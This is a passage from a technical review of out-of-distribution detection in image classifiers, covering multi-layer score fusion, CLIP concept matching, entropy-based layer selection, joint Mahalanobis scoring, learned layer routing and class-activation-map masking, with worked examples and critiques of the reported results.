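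The method improved detection of some novelties but worsened detection of others. The table gives AUROCs in per cent for a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100. "Largest logit" is a score from the ordinary output, and ES-OOD takes the highest novelty score from any layer.

| Method | SVHN (far-OOD) | CIFAR-10 (near-OOD) | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest logit | 83.5 | 77.1 | 80.3 |
| ES-OOD | 94.6 | 73.5 | 84.0 |
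| Prototype Fusion | 96.3 | 67.6 | 82.0 |

The paper prints an average of 88.9% for both Prototype Fusion and ES-OOD, but Prototype Fusion's two figures average 82.0%. The correct average for ES-OOD is 84.0%, which puts it ahead.

The pattern fits the averaging calculation. House numbers differ from CIFAR-100 photographs in colour and texture, so all three stages can help. CIFAR-10 photographs look much like CIFAR-100 photographs until the network recognises the objects, so the earlier stages add mostly noise. Averaging a score with an AUROC of 77.1% and two independent, uninformative scores would give 67%. This is very close to the observed figure, but partly by luck, because Prototype Fusion does not use the largest logit at its last stage.

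Near-OOD detection did not always suffer. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, Prototype Fusion distinguished CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 88.3%, compared with 86.4% for the largest logit.

The ImageNet results are harder to interpret. For a ResNet-50, Gul and colleagues report an AUROC of 51% for the energy score on iNaturalist plants, which is about chance. Karmacharya and colleagues report 91% for the same score with the same type of network and dataset. The trained weights or the implementations must differ, and Prototype Fusion's lead over the energy score on this network may be due in large part to the weak baseline.

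### CLIP and maximum concept matching

CLIP has two networks, one that turns an image into a vector and one that does the same for text. Its developers trained them together so that an image and its caption give similar vectors. To classify a photograph, one compares its vector I(x) with the text vector T(c) of a prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a dog". No training on the chosen classes is needed, which is why people call this zero-shot classification. The probability of class c is

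p(c | x) = exp( cos(I(x), T(c)) / τ ) / Σⱼ exp( cos(I(x), T(j)) / τ )

where τ is a temperature. Maximum concept matching (MCM) uses the largest of these probabilities as the familiarity score. It is the maximum softmax probability, with cosine similarities in place of logits.

Detection depends only on how images rank by score, even when the raw scores are nearly equal. Suppose τ is 1 and there are 1,000 classes. A familiar image with a cosine of 0.30 for its own class and 0.15 for each of the others scores 0.00116. An unfamiliar image whose best cosine is 0.22 scores 0.00107. Both scores are close to the 0.001 of an even split, but the familiar image still ranks higher.

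*Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025) extends MCM to intermediate layers. The method passes each layer's features through the projection that CLIP normally applies to the last layer, then compares the result with the same text vectors. This gives an MCM score for every layer without training. For networks trained as ordinary classifiers, the method applies the original classification layer to the intermediate features and uses the maximum softmax probability as the score.

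### Seven backbones

They applied this to seven types of vision backbone, with ImageNet as the ID set and four OOD sets. The backbones were CLIP, two later networks trained on images and text (SigLIP 2 and the Perception Encoder), three trained on unlabelled images (DINOv2, MAE and MoCo v3), and vision transformers trained on labelled images.

Single intermediate layers rarely did better than the last one, with isolated exceptions such as a lower FPR95 at layer 3 of DINOv2. Averaging the scores of several layers, including the last, consistently helped most versions of CLIP, gave moderate gains for MAE and MoCo v3, and made almost no difference for the supervised transformers. Of all possible combinations that included the last layer, the best usually had three to six layers.

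They attribute this to CLIP's layers having quite different features but often agreeing on the predicted class. In the averaging calculation, different features should lower the correlation between the layers' scores, and agreement on the class suggests that the intermediate layers are good enough to contribute. In the supervised transformers, by contrast, the early predictions were spread almost evenly over the classes and carried little information.

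The result for supervised transformers may be due more to the score than to the layers. The classification layer was trained only on the last layer's features, so it may be unable to use information that an earlier layer holds in another form. Karmacharya and colleagues built a separate score for each layer of an ImageNet-trained transformer and found that intermediate layers helped. Adding them also improved a nearest-neighbour score, but worsened a variant of the Mahalanobis score in some cases.

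Karmacharya and colleagues' method improved detection mostly on far-OOD images. With the transformer, it had an AUROC of 98.6% on MNIST digits, against 94.7% for the best alternative, and 87.3% on NINCO, against 87.2% for the Mahalanobis variant. With a ResNet-50, it had 78.4% on NINCO, lower than the Mahalanobis variant's 81.9%.

The table shows how FPR95 changed in CLIP when Meza De la Jara and colleagues replaced the last layer's MCM score with an average over selected layers. RN50x4 is a convolutional network and the other three are transformers, of which ViT-L/14 is the largest.

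| CLIP image network | iNaturalist (plants) | SUN (scenes) | Places (scenes) | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 33.9 → 12.0 | 41.0 → 29.0 | 46.7 → 35.7 | 60.9 → 39.4 | 45.6 → 29.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 30.7 → 16.0 | 37.4 → 45.6 | 43.7 → 35.7 | 57.3 → 25.5 | 42.3 → 30.7 |
| RN50x4 | 44.0 → 41.8 | 35.1 → 31.8 | 44.3 → 40.5 | 57.2 → 52.4 | 45.2 → 41.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | 24.9 → 25.2 | 29.6 → 29.2 | 35.5 → 35.0 | 58.7 → 59.0 | 37.2 → 37.1 |

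For ViT-B/16, the average improved by almost 12 points, but the result on SUN became 8 points worse. SUN and Places both consist of scenes, so the type of picture cannot explain why only Places improved. ViT-L/14 showed practically no gain.

Some of the improvement on Places may come from rejecting images that contain ImageNet objects, the contamination that Bitterwolf and colleagues found. Fusion also raised AUROC on NINCO, which is free of this problem, from 73.5% to 81.0%, and on SSB-Hard, another near-OOD set, from 62.7% to 70.4%. These are the strongest results for fusion on near-OOD images, although AUROC was low before fusion. The supervised transformer of Karmacharya and colleagues reached about 87% on NINCO, but it had the advantage of training on ImageNet labels.

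Using a better last-layer score can help more than adding layers. CSP, which also compares images with a large set of words outside the ID classes, had an average FPR95 of 17.5% using only the last layer of ViT-B/16, compared with 30.7% for MCM with fusion. Adding intermediate layers to CSP lowered its FPR95 to 15.5%. GL-MCM, which adds patch-level matching to MCM, had an FPR95 of 35.3% with the last layer.

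Meza De la Jara and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument for fusion, but one of its conclusions is wrong. Their proposition states that averaging makes the gap between the mean ID and OOD scores larger than the gap at any single layer. But if the gaps at two layers are 0.3 and 0.1, the gap for the average is 0.2, which is smaller than the 0.3 at the first layer. Fusion can still improve detection by reducing the spread of the scores.

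### Choosing layers by entropy

The best layers depend on the ID data. Only four layer combinations were among the 50 best for both ImageNet and Pascal-VOC, a set of photographs of common objects. Meza De la Jara and colleagues therefore choose the layers with a rule that needs only unlabelled ID images.

The rule considers combinations of up to five layers, always including the last. With 12 layers, there are 562 such combinations. For each one, it calculates the average MCM score of every ID image and sorts the scores into a histogram with B bins. If p_b is the share of images in bin b, the entropy of the histogram is

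H = −Σ_b p_b · log p_b

The rule picks the combination of layers with the lowest entropy, and the detector uses it for every image. Low entropy means familiar images get similar scores. In the experiments, combinations with lower entropy tended to have a lower FPR95.

Nothing guarantees this relationship, since the rule uses no OOD images. A layer that gave every image the same score would have an entropy of zero and detect nothing. Averaging the last layer's scores with this constant would halve their spread, which can lower the entropy if the bins have a fixed width, but it would not change the ranking of images.

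Choosing layers at random did about as well on average as the entropy rule. The results of random choices varied widely, according to the paper, so the rule's main benefit may be that it avoids bad combinations. Much of the average gain seems to come from using a few layers, regardless of which ones.

The number of bins can also change which combination the rule picks. Suppose the histogram runs from 0 to 1. Combination A gives half of the ID images a score of 0.24 and the other half 0.26. Combination B splits the images evenly among scores of 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70. With four bins, A's scores fall on both sides of the boundary at 0.25 and have an entropy of 0.69, while B's all fall into one bin and have an entropy of 0. The rule picks B, although its scores are more spread out. With 16 bins, A still has an entropy of 0.69 but B has 1.39, so the rule picks A.

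### Medical images

In *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation*, Rai, Di Salvo and colleagues (2026) found this sensitivity in practice with two medical versions of CLIP, UniMedCLIP and BioMedCLIP. On brain scans, with fewer than 1,000 ID images, changing the number of bins between 4 and 64 lowered AUROC by up to 19.3 points. To address this, they calculate the entropy with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 bins and choose the combination with the lowest average.

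The table compares the AUROCs, in per cent, of the last layer and both versions of the rule. MIDOG contains cell images cut from tissue slides, and OASIS contains magnetic resonance (MRI) scans of the brain.

| ID images and model | Near-OOD: last layer | Near-OOD: rule with 16 bins | Near-OOD: rule with five bin counts | Far-OOD: last layer | Far-OOD: rule with 16 bins | Far-OOD: rule with five bin counts |
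|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIDOG, UniMedCLIP | 50.5 | 29.1 | 54.6 | 84.3 | 97.1 | 97.4 |
| MIDOG, BioMedCLIP | 52.7 | 32.1 | 36.4 | 46.3 | 99.8 | 99.5 |
| OASIS, UniMedCLIP | 55.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 8.6 | 97.7 | 99.2 |
| OASIS, BioMedCLIP | 90.4 | 50.0 | 97.3 | 49.0 | 60.7 | 100.0 |

Fusion helped in every far-OOD test, often by a large margin. On near-OOD tissue images, which come from other cancers, species and scanners, the results were around or below chance. An AUROC of 29% means that these images usually received lower novelty scores than the ID images.

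The perfect near-OOD scores on OASIS are less impressive than they look, because the near-OOD images are computed tomography (CT) scans, which differ visibly from MRI scans. These CT scans would probably count as far-OOD by the definition used for photographs.

### Combining tests from every layer

Instead of averaging the scores, a detector could test each layer separately and reject an image if its score at any layer is unusual. This catches novelty that is visible at only one depth, but false alarms accumulate, as they did with the greedy rule that Lin and colleagues tried. Five independent tests, each with a 5% false alarm rate, would together reject 23% of familiar images.

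Statisticians call this the multiple testing problem. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Multitesting-based Layer-wise Feature Fusion* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies standard solutions to it in a method called MLOD. MLOD first converts each layer's score into a p-value, the share of held-out ID images with a score at least as low. A p-value of 0.02 means that only 2% of those images look at least as strange at that layer. This conversion puts the scores from all layers on the same scale and, unlike MOOD's correction, also adjusts for differences in their spread.

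Fisher's method adds up the logarithms of the m p-values:

F = −2 · Σᵢ log pᵢ

Fisher's method rejects the image if F exceeds a threshold from the chi-squared distribution with 2m degrees of freedom, where m is the number of layers. For five layers and a false alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is 18.3. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead sorts the p-values from lowest to highest and rejects the image if the k-th value is at most 0.05 · k / m for any k.

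Fisher's method and Benjamini–Hochberg detect different patterns of p-values. Suppose the five p-values are 0.06, 0.07, 0.08, 0.09 and 0.10. None is low enough to reject the image on its own, but F is 25.4, so Fisher's method rejects it. Benjamini–Hochberg accepts it because each p-value is above its threshold (0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, respectively). If one p-value is 0.005 and the other four are 0.5, F is only 16.1 and Fisher's method accepts the image, while Benjamini–Hochberg rejects it. Fisher's method in effect averages log p-values, so, like other averages, it can miss novelty that only one layer detects.

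Fisher's threshold also assumes that the layers' p-values are independent. If all five layers always gave the same p-value, F would exceed 18.3 whenever that value was below 0.16, and the detector would reject 16% of familiar images instead of the intended 5%. Setting the threshold from held-out values of F would avoid this error.

Using Fisher's method to combine nearest-neighbour scores from several layers of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 gave an average FPR95 of 7.5%, compared with 24.1% for the last layer alone. AUROC rose only from 95.8% to 96.9%. On CIFAR-100, FPR95 fell from 67.8% to 34.8% and AUROC rose from 83.4% to 93.3%.

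MLOD is also one of the few fusion methods tested on trained exits. Li and colleagues applied it to the five exits of an MSDNet, using energy scores. Their CIFAR-100 comparison with single exits is unreliable because it is meant to cover eight OOD sets but reuses the single-exit averages that Lin and colleagues calculated over ten. The CIFAR-10 results do not have this problem. The table gives FPR95 in per cent.

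| OOD set | Last exit | MOOD | Fisher's method, all five exits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 34.1 | 30.9 | 40.0 |
| LSUN (cropped scenes) | 5.9 | 5.7 | 4.0 |
| Textures | 55.1 | 58.1 | 57.9 |
| iSUN (shrunken scenes) | 33.3 | 33.8 | 22.7 |
| LSUN (shrunken scenes) | 31.6 | 32.3 | 21.0 |
| Average | 32.0 | 32.2 | 29.1 |

The average gain comes almost entirely from the two sets of shrunken scenes, where resizing may have left artefacts that early exits can detect. On the other three sets, Fisher's method worsened average FPR95 from 31.7% to 34.0% but improved average AUROC from 91.3% to 93.2%, so whether combining these exits helps there depends on the measure.

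Averages and combined p-values both start from a separate score for each layer. Hossain and colleagues point out that adding these scores misses how features in different layers normally vary together, which a joint covariance can capture.

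## Modelling layers jointly and choosing layers for each input

Some detectors model several layers together with a joint covariance. Others still average layer scores but train a small network to choose which layers to include for each image, because the most useful layers differ between images.

### Features that do not fit together

Suppose a detector reads one feature, a, from a shallow layer and one feature, b, from a deep layer. For ID images, each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation r is 0.9. An additive detector calculates a squared distance at each layer and uses the sum, a² + b². A joint detector calculates one Mahalanobis distance from the covariance of both features:

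d² = (a² + b² − 2rab) / (1 − r²)

The points (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −1.5) have the same summed squared distance, 4.5. Their joint squared distances are about 2.4 and 45. The reason is easier to see if one rearranges the formula:

d² = a² + (b − ra)² / (1 − r²)

The first term measures how unusual the shallow feature is. The second compares the deep feature with the value predicted from the shallow one. If a is 1.5, the predicted b is 1.35, and ID images vary around that prediction with a variance of only 0.19. A b of 1.5 fits well, while a b of −1.5 is far off, although it would be unremarkable by itself. A joint detector might therefore catch an image with the texture of fur and the deep features of a truck.

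Joint modelling helps detect novel images that break the normal correlations between features, but it can make it harder to detect those that exaggerate them. This is because the joint distance is more lenient when both features deviate in the usual direction. If the features follow a bell curve, the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images is about 7.4 for the sum and 6.0 for the joint distance. The point (2.2, 2.2) has a sum of 9.7 and a joint distance of 5.1, so the additive detector rejects it and the joint one accepts it.

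### How MM++ combines two layers

Hossain and colleagues' MM++ applies joint scoring to whole feature vectors. It extends *Mahalanobis++* (2025), a single-layer detector that scales each image's feature vector to length 1 before computing the Mahalanobis distance. Scaling helps because feature lengths vary strongly within and between classes, so a single shared covariance matrix describes the raw features poorly. MM++ scales the features at every layer, which also keeps layers with large values from dominating the score.

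MM++ then chooses the layers. At each layer it calculates the covariance of the ID features around their class means, and finds the variance along each independent direction. If vᵢ is the share of the total variance in direction i, the entropy is

H = −Σᵢ vᵢ · ln vᵢ

which is high when the variance spreads over many directions. Dividing H by the number of features, D, gives the entropy density, and the method looks for large drops in density from one layer to the next:

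Δ_ℓ = H_ℓ₋₁ / D_ℓ₋₁ − H_ℓ / D_ℓ

Suppose two successive layers have four features each. In the first, the variance is the same in every direction, so the entropy is 1.39. In the second, one direction holds 70% of the variance and the others 10% each, so the entropy is 0.94. The densities are 0.35 and 0.24, a drop of 0.11. Hossain and colleagues interpret a large drop as a sign that the network is discarding variation within classes. MM++ always uses the layer just before the classifier and adds the K − 1 intermediate layers with the largest drops, which means one added layer at the default K of 2.

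Entropy density does not quite account for differences in layer width, although the paper says it does. The highest possible entropy for a layer with D features is ln D, which grows much more slowly than D. A layer with 96 features and evenly spread variance has a density of 0.048, while one with 192 such features has 0.027. The rule would record a drop here although nothing had been compressed. This doesn't matter in a standard vision transformer, where all layers have the same width, but it could distort the choice of layers in networks that widen with depth. Dividing the entropy by ln D instead of D would avoid the problem.

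MM++ next joins the two scaled vectors end to end. For ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with 768 features per layer, this gives 1,536 features and a covariance matrix with over a million distinct entries. With limited data, some estimated variances will be much smaller than the true ones, and the Mahalanobis distance divides by these estimates. If the true variance in one direction is 0.1 but the estimate is 0.001, an ordinary deviation of 0.3 adds 90 to the squared distance instead of 0.9.

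Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage reduces this error by mixing the estimated matrix S with a much simpler one:

S_shrunk = (1 − γ) · S + γ · v · I

Here v is the average variance of the features, I is the identity matrix, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that a formula sets from the ID data. In the two-feature example, a γ of 0.1 would lower the correlation from 0.9 to 0.81 and the joint distance of (1.5, −1.5) from 45 to 24. At γ = 1 the correlations would be zero and the detector would add squared distances again. Shrinkage therefore makes the detector somewhat less sensitive to mismatched features, but it protects against noise.

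The final score is the negative squared distance to the nearest class mean, calculated with the shrunken matrix. Fitting the method to ViT-B/16 took 55 seconds and needed no OOD images.

### What the joint score detects

With ImageNet-1K as the ID set, MM++ averaged 92.2% AUROC over five OOD sets, compared with 89.8% for Mahalanobis++. About two-thirds of this gain came from Textures, where the AUROC rose from 89.3% to 97.0%. On the other four sets, the change ranged from −0.3 to +2.3 points.

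X-Mahalanobis did better than both, with 94.3%. *X-Mahalanobis* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes blending the features of several layers with calculated weights and taking one Mahalanobis distance in the blended space. Hossain and colleagues instead describe the method as a weighted sum of distances from each layer. Neither version models how the layers vary together. Blending could hide a mismatch between layers, since the average of 1.5 and −1.5 is 0, the most typical value.

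The comparison does not show which way of combining layers is best, because X-Mahalanobis also involved fine-tuning the network on ID images, which took about 29 hours. Wei and colleagues also tested their method without fine-tuning, and that version would have been a fairer comparison for MM++.

Hossain and colleagues also tested on ImageNet-LT, a long-tailed version of ImageNet in which some classes have many training images and others few. Across six OOD sets, MM++ had the highest average AUROC, 83.9%, compared with 83.5% for X-Mahalanobis and 80.2% for Mahalanobis++. X-Mahalanobis had a better FPR95 than MM++, 48.0% against 50.2%.

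Only two of the six sets, NINCO and OpenImage-O, consist of images from new classes. The other four, which the paper calls near-OOD, show known classes in a different form. They are ImageNet-C (damaged photographs), ImageNet-R (renditions), ImageNet-ES (altered recordings of ImageNet pictures) and ImageNet-V2 (newly collected photographs of the same classes). The table separates the two groups and gives the average AUROC in per cent for three transformers and a convolutional network, ConvNeXt-T.

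| Network | New classes: Mahalanobis++ | New classes: MM++ | Known classes: Mahalanobis++ | Known classes: MM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 93.1 | 93.9 | 73.8 | 78.9 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 89.9 | 90.2 | 75.1 | 77.1 |
| Swin-T | 89.5 | 89.0 | 75.9 | 80.6 |
| EVA02-S14 | 92.3 | 84.8 | 72.6 | 83.4 |

Adding an intermediate layer mainly helped detect changes in the appearance of known classes. It barely affected the detection of new classes in three networks and made it much worse in EVA02-S14, where FPR95 on OpenImage-O rose from 20% to 67%. A full-spectrum evaluation, which requires detectors to accept altered pictures of known classes, would count most of the apparent improvement as extra errors. On ImageNet-V2, whose images are ordinary photographs of known classes, an AUROC close to 50% is arguably the right result.

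The gain also depends on how the network was trained. On the four test sets with known classes, MM++ improved on Mahalanobis++ for 22 of 33 networks. It gave no clear benefit for DeiT3 transformers, possibly because their heavy data augmentation makes intermediate features more like the final ones. On a SigLIP transformer, its AUROC was 66.2%, compared with 71.9% for the single layer.

### Joint modelling or shrinkage

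An ablation on ImageNet-C, with ViT-B/16 and ImageNet-LT as the ID set, suggests that shrinkage is essential.

| Layers used | Shrinkage | AUROC (%) | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last feature layer (Mahalanobis++) | No | 74.9 | 73.1 |
| Selected layers, last not guaranteed | No | 73.5 | 83.5 |
| Last and one selected layer | No | 76.1 | 71.3 |
| Last and one selected layer | Yes | 84.4 | 53.8 |

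Adding the second layer raises AUROC by only 1.2 points without shrinkage, but by 9.5 points with it. Two other results suggest that shrinkage would not have helped the single layer as much. First, when Hossain and colleagues varied K, AUROC rose sharply from K = 1, which uses only the last feature layer, to K = 2. If the K = 1 version followed the rest of the method, it used shrinkage too. Second, they added shrinkage to Mahalanobis++, and no AUROC changed by more than 0.05 points. However, this test used the balanced ImageNet-1K, where the covariance is easier to estimate than on long-tailed data.

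So the second layer probably contributes, and shrinkage makes its contribution usable. It is still unclear how much of the gain comes from modelling the two layers *jointly*. A test would need to use the same two layers with shrinkage, but set all correlations between layers to zero. X-Mahalanobis cannot serve as that control because it uses different layers and fine-tuning.

As layers were added, AUROC fell at K = 3 and rose again for larger K. The drop may have occurred because the next layers mostly repeated information while making the covariance harder to estimate.

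PRISM, the detector in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, also scales and joins features from several layers, but handles their large joint covariance differently. It uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which ID images vary most, then calculates a Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean within those directions. For the remainder outside them, it uses only the squared length, so it never divides by a tiny variance. The score is the negative product of the distance and this squared length. A large deviation in one factor can be hidden if the other is small, although with many features neither is likely to be close to zero.

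PRISM had the best average AUROC of the detectors tested across photographs, medical images and industrial inspection, with the same settings throughout. Its developers avoided tuning on OOD images because the resulting layer weights depend on which images are used. When they fitted the layer weights of Lee and colleagues' detector to several OOD sets, shallow layers received the most weight for some medical images and deeper layers for ImageNet. Even NINCO and SSB-Hard, both near-OOD sets for ImageNet, led to different weights.

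### Learning which layers to trust

If the best weights depend on the novelty, a detector could try to choose layers separately for each image. *Not All Layers Are Equal* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and Ranasinghe, 2026) introduces Voyager, which trains a small network, called a router, to do this for CLIP. MOOD chose an exit by file size so that it could skip later layers, but Voyager runs the whole CLIP network and chooses which layers' scores to average.

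They also prove that adding a layer widens the gap between the mean ID and OOD scores only if the layer's own gap is larger than the average gap of the layers already included. This condition does not account for the spread of the scores, which also affects detection.

Voyager considers every combination of layers that includes the last one and at most eight others. CLIP's ViT-B/16 has 12 layers, which gives 1,981 combinations. For combination i, the score Eᵢ(x) is the average of its layers' GL-MCM scores, which compare both the whole image and its patches with the class names.

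Different combinations give ID images different typical scores. During training, Voyager therefore measures each score from the threshold bᵢ that accepts 95% of ID images:

Dᵢ(x) = (Eᵢ(x) − bᵢ) / σᵢ

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of the ID scores. If bᵢ is 0.30 and σᵢ is 0.05, a score of 0.40 gives +2 and a score of 0.25 gives −1. A positive value means that the combination would accept the image.

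The router learns from four ID images per class and 5,078 web images that stand in for novel ones. The training target is the 32 combinations with the highest Dᵢ for an ID image and the 32 with the lowest for a web image. Using several targets works better than using only the best one, because many combinations are nearly tied. The router takes the image's features averaged over the layers and outputs a probability for each combination. At test time, each of five routers picks its most probable combination, and the final score is the average of the five results.

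With ImageNet-1K as the ID set, Voyager's average FPR95 over four OOD sets was 18.9%, compared with 30.7% for the fixed fusion of Meza De la Jara and colleagues. AUROC rose only from 93.5% to 94.5%, which is consistent with a training method built around the 95% threshold. The improvement was largest on scenes and plants, but fixed fusion was better on Textures by both measures. When De la Jara and colleagues trained new sets of five routers from other random starts, FPR95 averaged 19.9%.

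### Routing or outside data

Unlike fixed fusion, Voyager chooses layers for each image and learns from web images. The controls below help to separate the effects of these two differences. All of them use ViT-B/16, with FPR95 averaged over the same four OOD sets.

| Detector | Stand-in outliers | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | None | 45.6 |
| One combination for all images | Web images | 34.6 |
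| Combination with the highest score for each image | None | 28.9 |
| Voyager | Features synthesised from ID images | 27.4 |
| Voyager | Small crops of ID images | 26.7 |
| Voyager | Flower photographs | 23.7 |
| Voyager | Web images | 18.9 |
| Classifier that separates ID images from web images | Web images | 54.4 |

A router trained on crops of ID images lowers FPR95 by about 8 points compared with one fixed combination, and replacing the crops with web images lowers it by another 8. So roughly half of the gain in this comparison depends on outside data. The other half is smaller against stronger baselines. Taking the highest score of any combination requires no training, and its FPR95 is within about 2 points of the ID-crop router's. Fixed fusion has an FPR95 of 30.7%, which is 4 points higher than that router's, but its AUROC is slightly better (93.5% against 93.4%).

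The paper reports 34.6% for a fixed combination and also 30.7%, but the figures come from different scores. The 30.7% is the earlier result from Meza De la Jara and colleagues, which used plain MCM scores and layers chosen by entropy. The 34.6% uses GL-MCM scores and a combination chosen with the web images. This helps explain why even the best fixed combination in one of the paper's experiments reached only about 33.5%, although the candidates include every combination that Meza De la Jara and colleagues could have chosen. Other settings probably differ too, since the last layer alone has an FPR95 of 45.6% here but 35.3% in the published GL-MCM results. The fall from 34.6% to 18.9% is therefore the cleaner estimate of what the trained router adds, and the fall from 30.7% is the improvement over the earlier system.

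The outside data alone did not produce the gain. A classifier trained to separate ID images from web images, used directly as a detector, did worse than CLIP's last layer. De la Jara and colleagues also used the same web images in three methods that adapt CLIP's text prompts, and all three did worse than with their usual outliers. However, these methods were not designed for such data and were only minimally modified to use it.

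The router may also do some of the classification itself. Although training uses the adjusted distances Dᵢ, the test-time detector compares the raw scores Eᵢ. If an image scores 0.55 with one combination and 0.45 with another, and the threshold is 0.50, the router's choice decides whether the detector accepts the image. Training rewards the router for choosing high-scoring combinations for ID images and low-scoring ones for outliers, so it could improve detection by guessing which group an image belongs to, without finding the layers that carry the best evidence. Such a guess would be weak, given the 54.4%, but it might add something to CLIP's scores. Adding the classifier's output to a fixed-fusion score would test this.

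For the same reason, the paper's estimate of how much a router could improve is too optimistic. A selector that used the correct labels had an FPR95 of 7.1%. It could give each ID image its highest available score and each OOD image its lowest, which would separate the two groups even if all 1,981 scores were random.

The advantage of routing over fixed fusion was also much smaller in other settings. With CLIP's ViT-B/32, FPR95 was 28.6% for Voyager and 29.0% for fixed fusion, but Voyager had the lower AUROC. With the convolutional RN50x4, the FPR95 figures were 40.3% and 41.6%. When both methods used the stronger CSP score, FPR95 was 15.4% for routing and 15.5% for fixed fusion.

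### Choosing stand-in outliers

Voyager finds its web images automatically. It selects animals, plants and artefacts at least two steps away from every ID class in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, and downloads photographs of them from Wikimedia Commons. The search uses only the names of the ID classes, so it does not require advance knowledge of the OOD test sets. For Pascal-VOC, a new search based on that dataset's classes gave an average FPR95 of 18.4%, compared with 27.0% for fixed fusion.

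The source of the outliers matters, but there is no obvious rule for choosing one. With equal numbers of images, training on flowers gave an FPR95 of 23.7%, food 24.4%, cars 25.8% and birds 28.6%. A mixture of all four gave 28.0%, so variety alone does not explain why the web images worked well. Similarity to the test set is not enough either, since training on flowers gave an FPR95 of 16.0% on iNaturalist plants, compared with 3.9% for the web images.

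Detection generally improved with more web images but not with more ID images. In a version with eight routers, results were best with one or two ID images per class. De la Jara and colleagues suggest that additional ID images make the router fit the boundary between ID and web images too closely, although real novelties may lie elsewhere.

The photographs may also contain ID objects even after the search terms are filtered, just as Bitterwolf and colleagues found ID objects in OOD test sets. Training on such photographs would teach Voyager's router to prefer layers that make ID objects look OOD.

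## Local and global features in novelty detection

Most of the detectors described so far get their local evidence from early layers, but "local" can mean three things. A feature can be shallow, have high spatial resolution, or be regional, meaning that it describes one part of the image instead of the whole. Features from the first layers of an ordinary convolutional network have all three properties, but in other designs a feature can have some without the others.

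Features that describe a single region of an image can come from a network's deep layers. CLIP's ViT-B/16, which matches images with text, divides a photograph into a 14 × 14 grid of patches and keeps a separate feature vector for each patch through its last layer. In a photograph of a dog on a sofa, one patch vector may match "dog" and another "sofa". Recognizing these objects takes far more processing than finding an edge.

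Shallow features can be coarse. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, shrink a copy of each image to 4 × 4 pixels, enlarge it again and feed it into the network's first layer. Each of the 16 pixels summarises a sixteenth of the image, so the first layer receives a coarse version of the whole image.

High-resolution features can also be deep. In the network that Qendro and colleagues used on brain recordings, the last exit comes after the most layers and has the highest resolution.

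If adding an early exit improves a detector, any of the three properties could be responsible. MECAM is useful here because its trained exits differ in depth and resolution, and its developers tested every combination of exits. The method uses class activation maps, which show which parts of an image contribute to a classifier's score for a class.

### Class activation maps

*Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) describes class activation maps for networks that average each feature over all positions just before the final layer. If f_k(p) is the value of feature k at position p, and w_k,c is the weight that connects this feature to class c, the map is

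M_c(p) = Σ_k w_k,c · f_k(p)

Averaging the map over all positions gives the class's logit, apart from any constant term, so the map shows how much each position contributes to the logit.

Suppose a skin classifier's last layer has two features, each with a value at four positions, and the "melanoma" class gives these features weights of 2 and −1. If the first feature has the values 3, 1, 0 and 0 and the second has 0, 1, 2 and 0, the weighted sum at each position gives the map 6, 1, −2 and 0. The logit is the map's average, 1.25, and most of the evidence for melanoma comes from the first position.

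The drawback of a map from the last stage is its low resolution. In a standard ResNet with 224 × 224 pixel input images, that stage has only 7 × 7 positions, so each one corresponds to a square of 32 × 32 pixels. The first stage has 56 × 56 positions and gives a much finer map, but an exit there classifies less accurately, and its map may highlight the wrong places.

One way around this is to combine the exits' maps, as *AME-CAM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2023) does to outline brain tumours in MRI scans without training on hand-drawn outlines. The combined map reached a Dice coefficient of 0.695, and no single exit did better than 0.52. The Dice coefficient measures overlap with the true outline and is 1 for a perfect match.

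### Masking the evidence

MECAM (Multi-Exit Class Activation Map) uses these maps to detect novelty. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging Using Multi-Exit Class Activation Maps* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that a classifier depends heavily on certain parts of a familiar image, so hiding those parts should change the image's features a lot. An unfamiliar image has no such parts, so hiding whatever the map highlights should change its features little.

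MECAM attaches four exits to a ResNet, each with a convolutional layer and a classifier, and trains them jointly. For a new image x, the predicted class comes from the last exit. Each exit produces an activation map for every class, and a softmax over the classes scales the values at each position to between 0 and 1. MECAM then takes each exit's map for the predicted class and combines these maps into a weighted average, M(x), with more weight on exits with higher logits.

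The next step darkens the highlighted parts of the image:

x′ = x · (1 − M(x))

Suppose the four exits have weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and their maps have values of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9 at some pixel. The combined value is 0.75, so a pixel with a brightness of 0.8 drops to 0.2.

Finally, the network processes both versions of the image. If v and v′ are their feature vectors just before the final convolutional layer, each with d features, the score is

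s(x) = (1/d) · Σᵢ (vᵢ − v′ᵢ)²

A high score means the image is familiar. If masking a skin lesion changes the features from (2, 1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the score is 0.92. If masking a chest X-ray changes them from (0.6, 0.5, 0.4) to (0.5, 0.4, 0.4), the score is only 0.007.

The exits therefore affect only where the mask is placed. The score comes from one deep layer, so a novelty that appears only in the shallow features would not affect the score unless it also moved the mask. MOOD and layer-fusion detectors, by contrast, can take their scores from shallow layers.

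The score also depends on the size of the features, since doubling both vectors quadruples it. The X-ray in the example scores low partly because its features are small, whatever the mask covers. A useful control would be to darken the same area in every image, such as the centre, where a skin lesion usually lies. If that worked nearly as well, the maps would matter less than the size of the features.

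### Skin and tissue against X-rays

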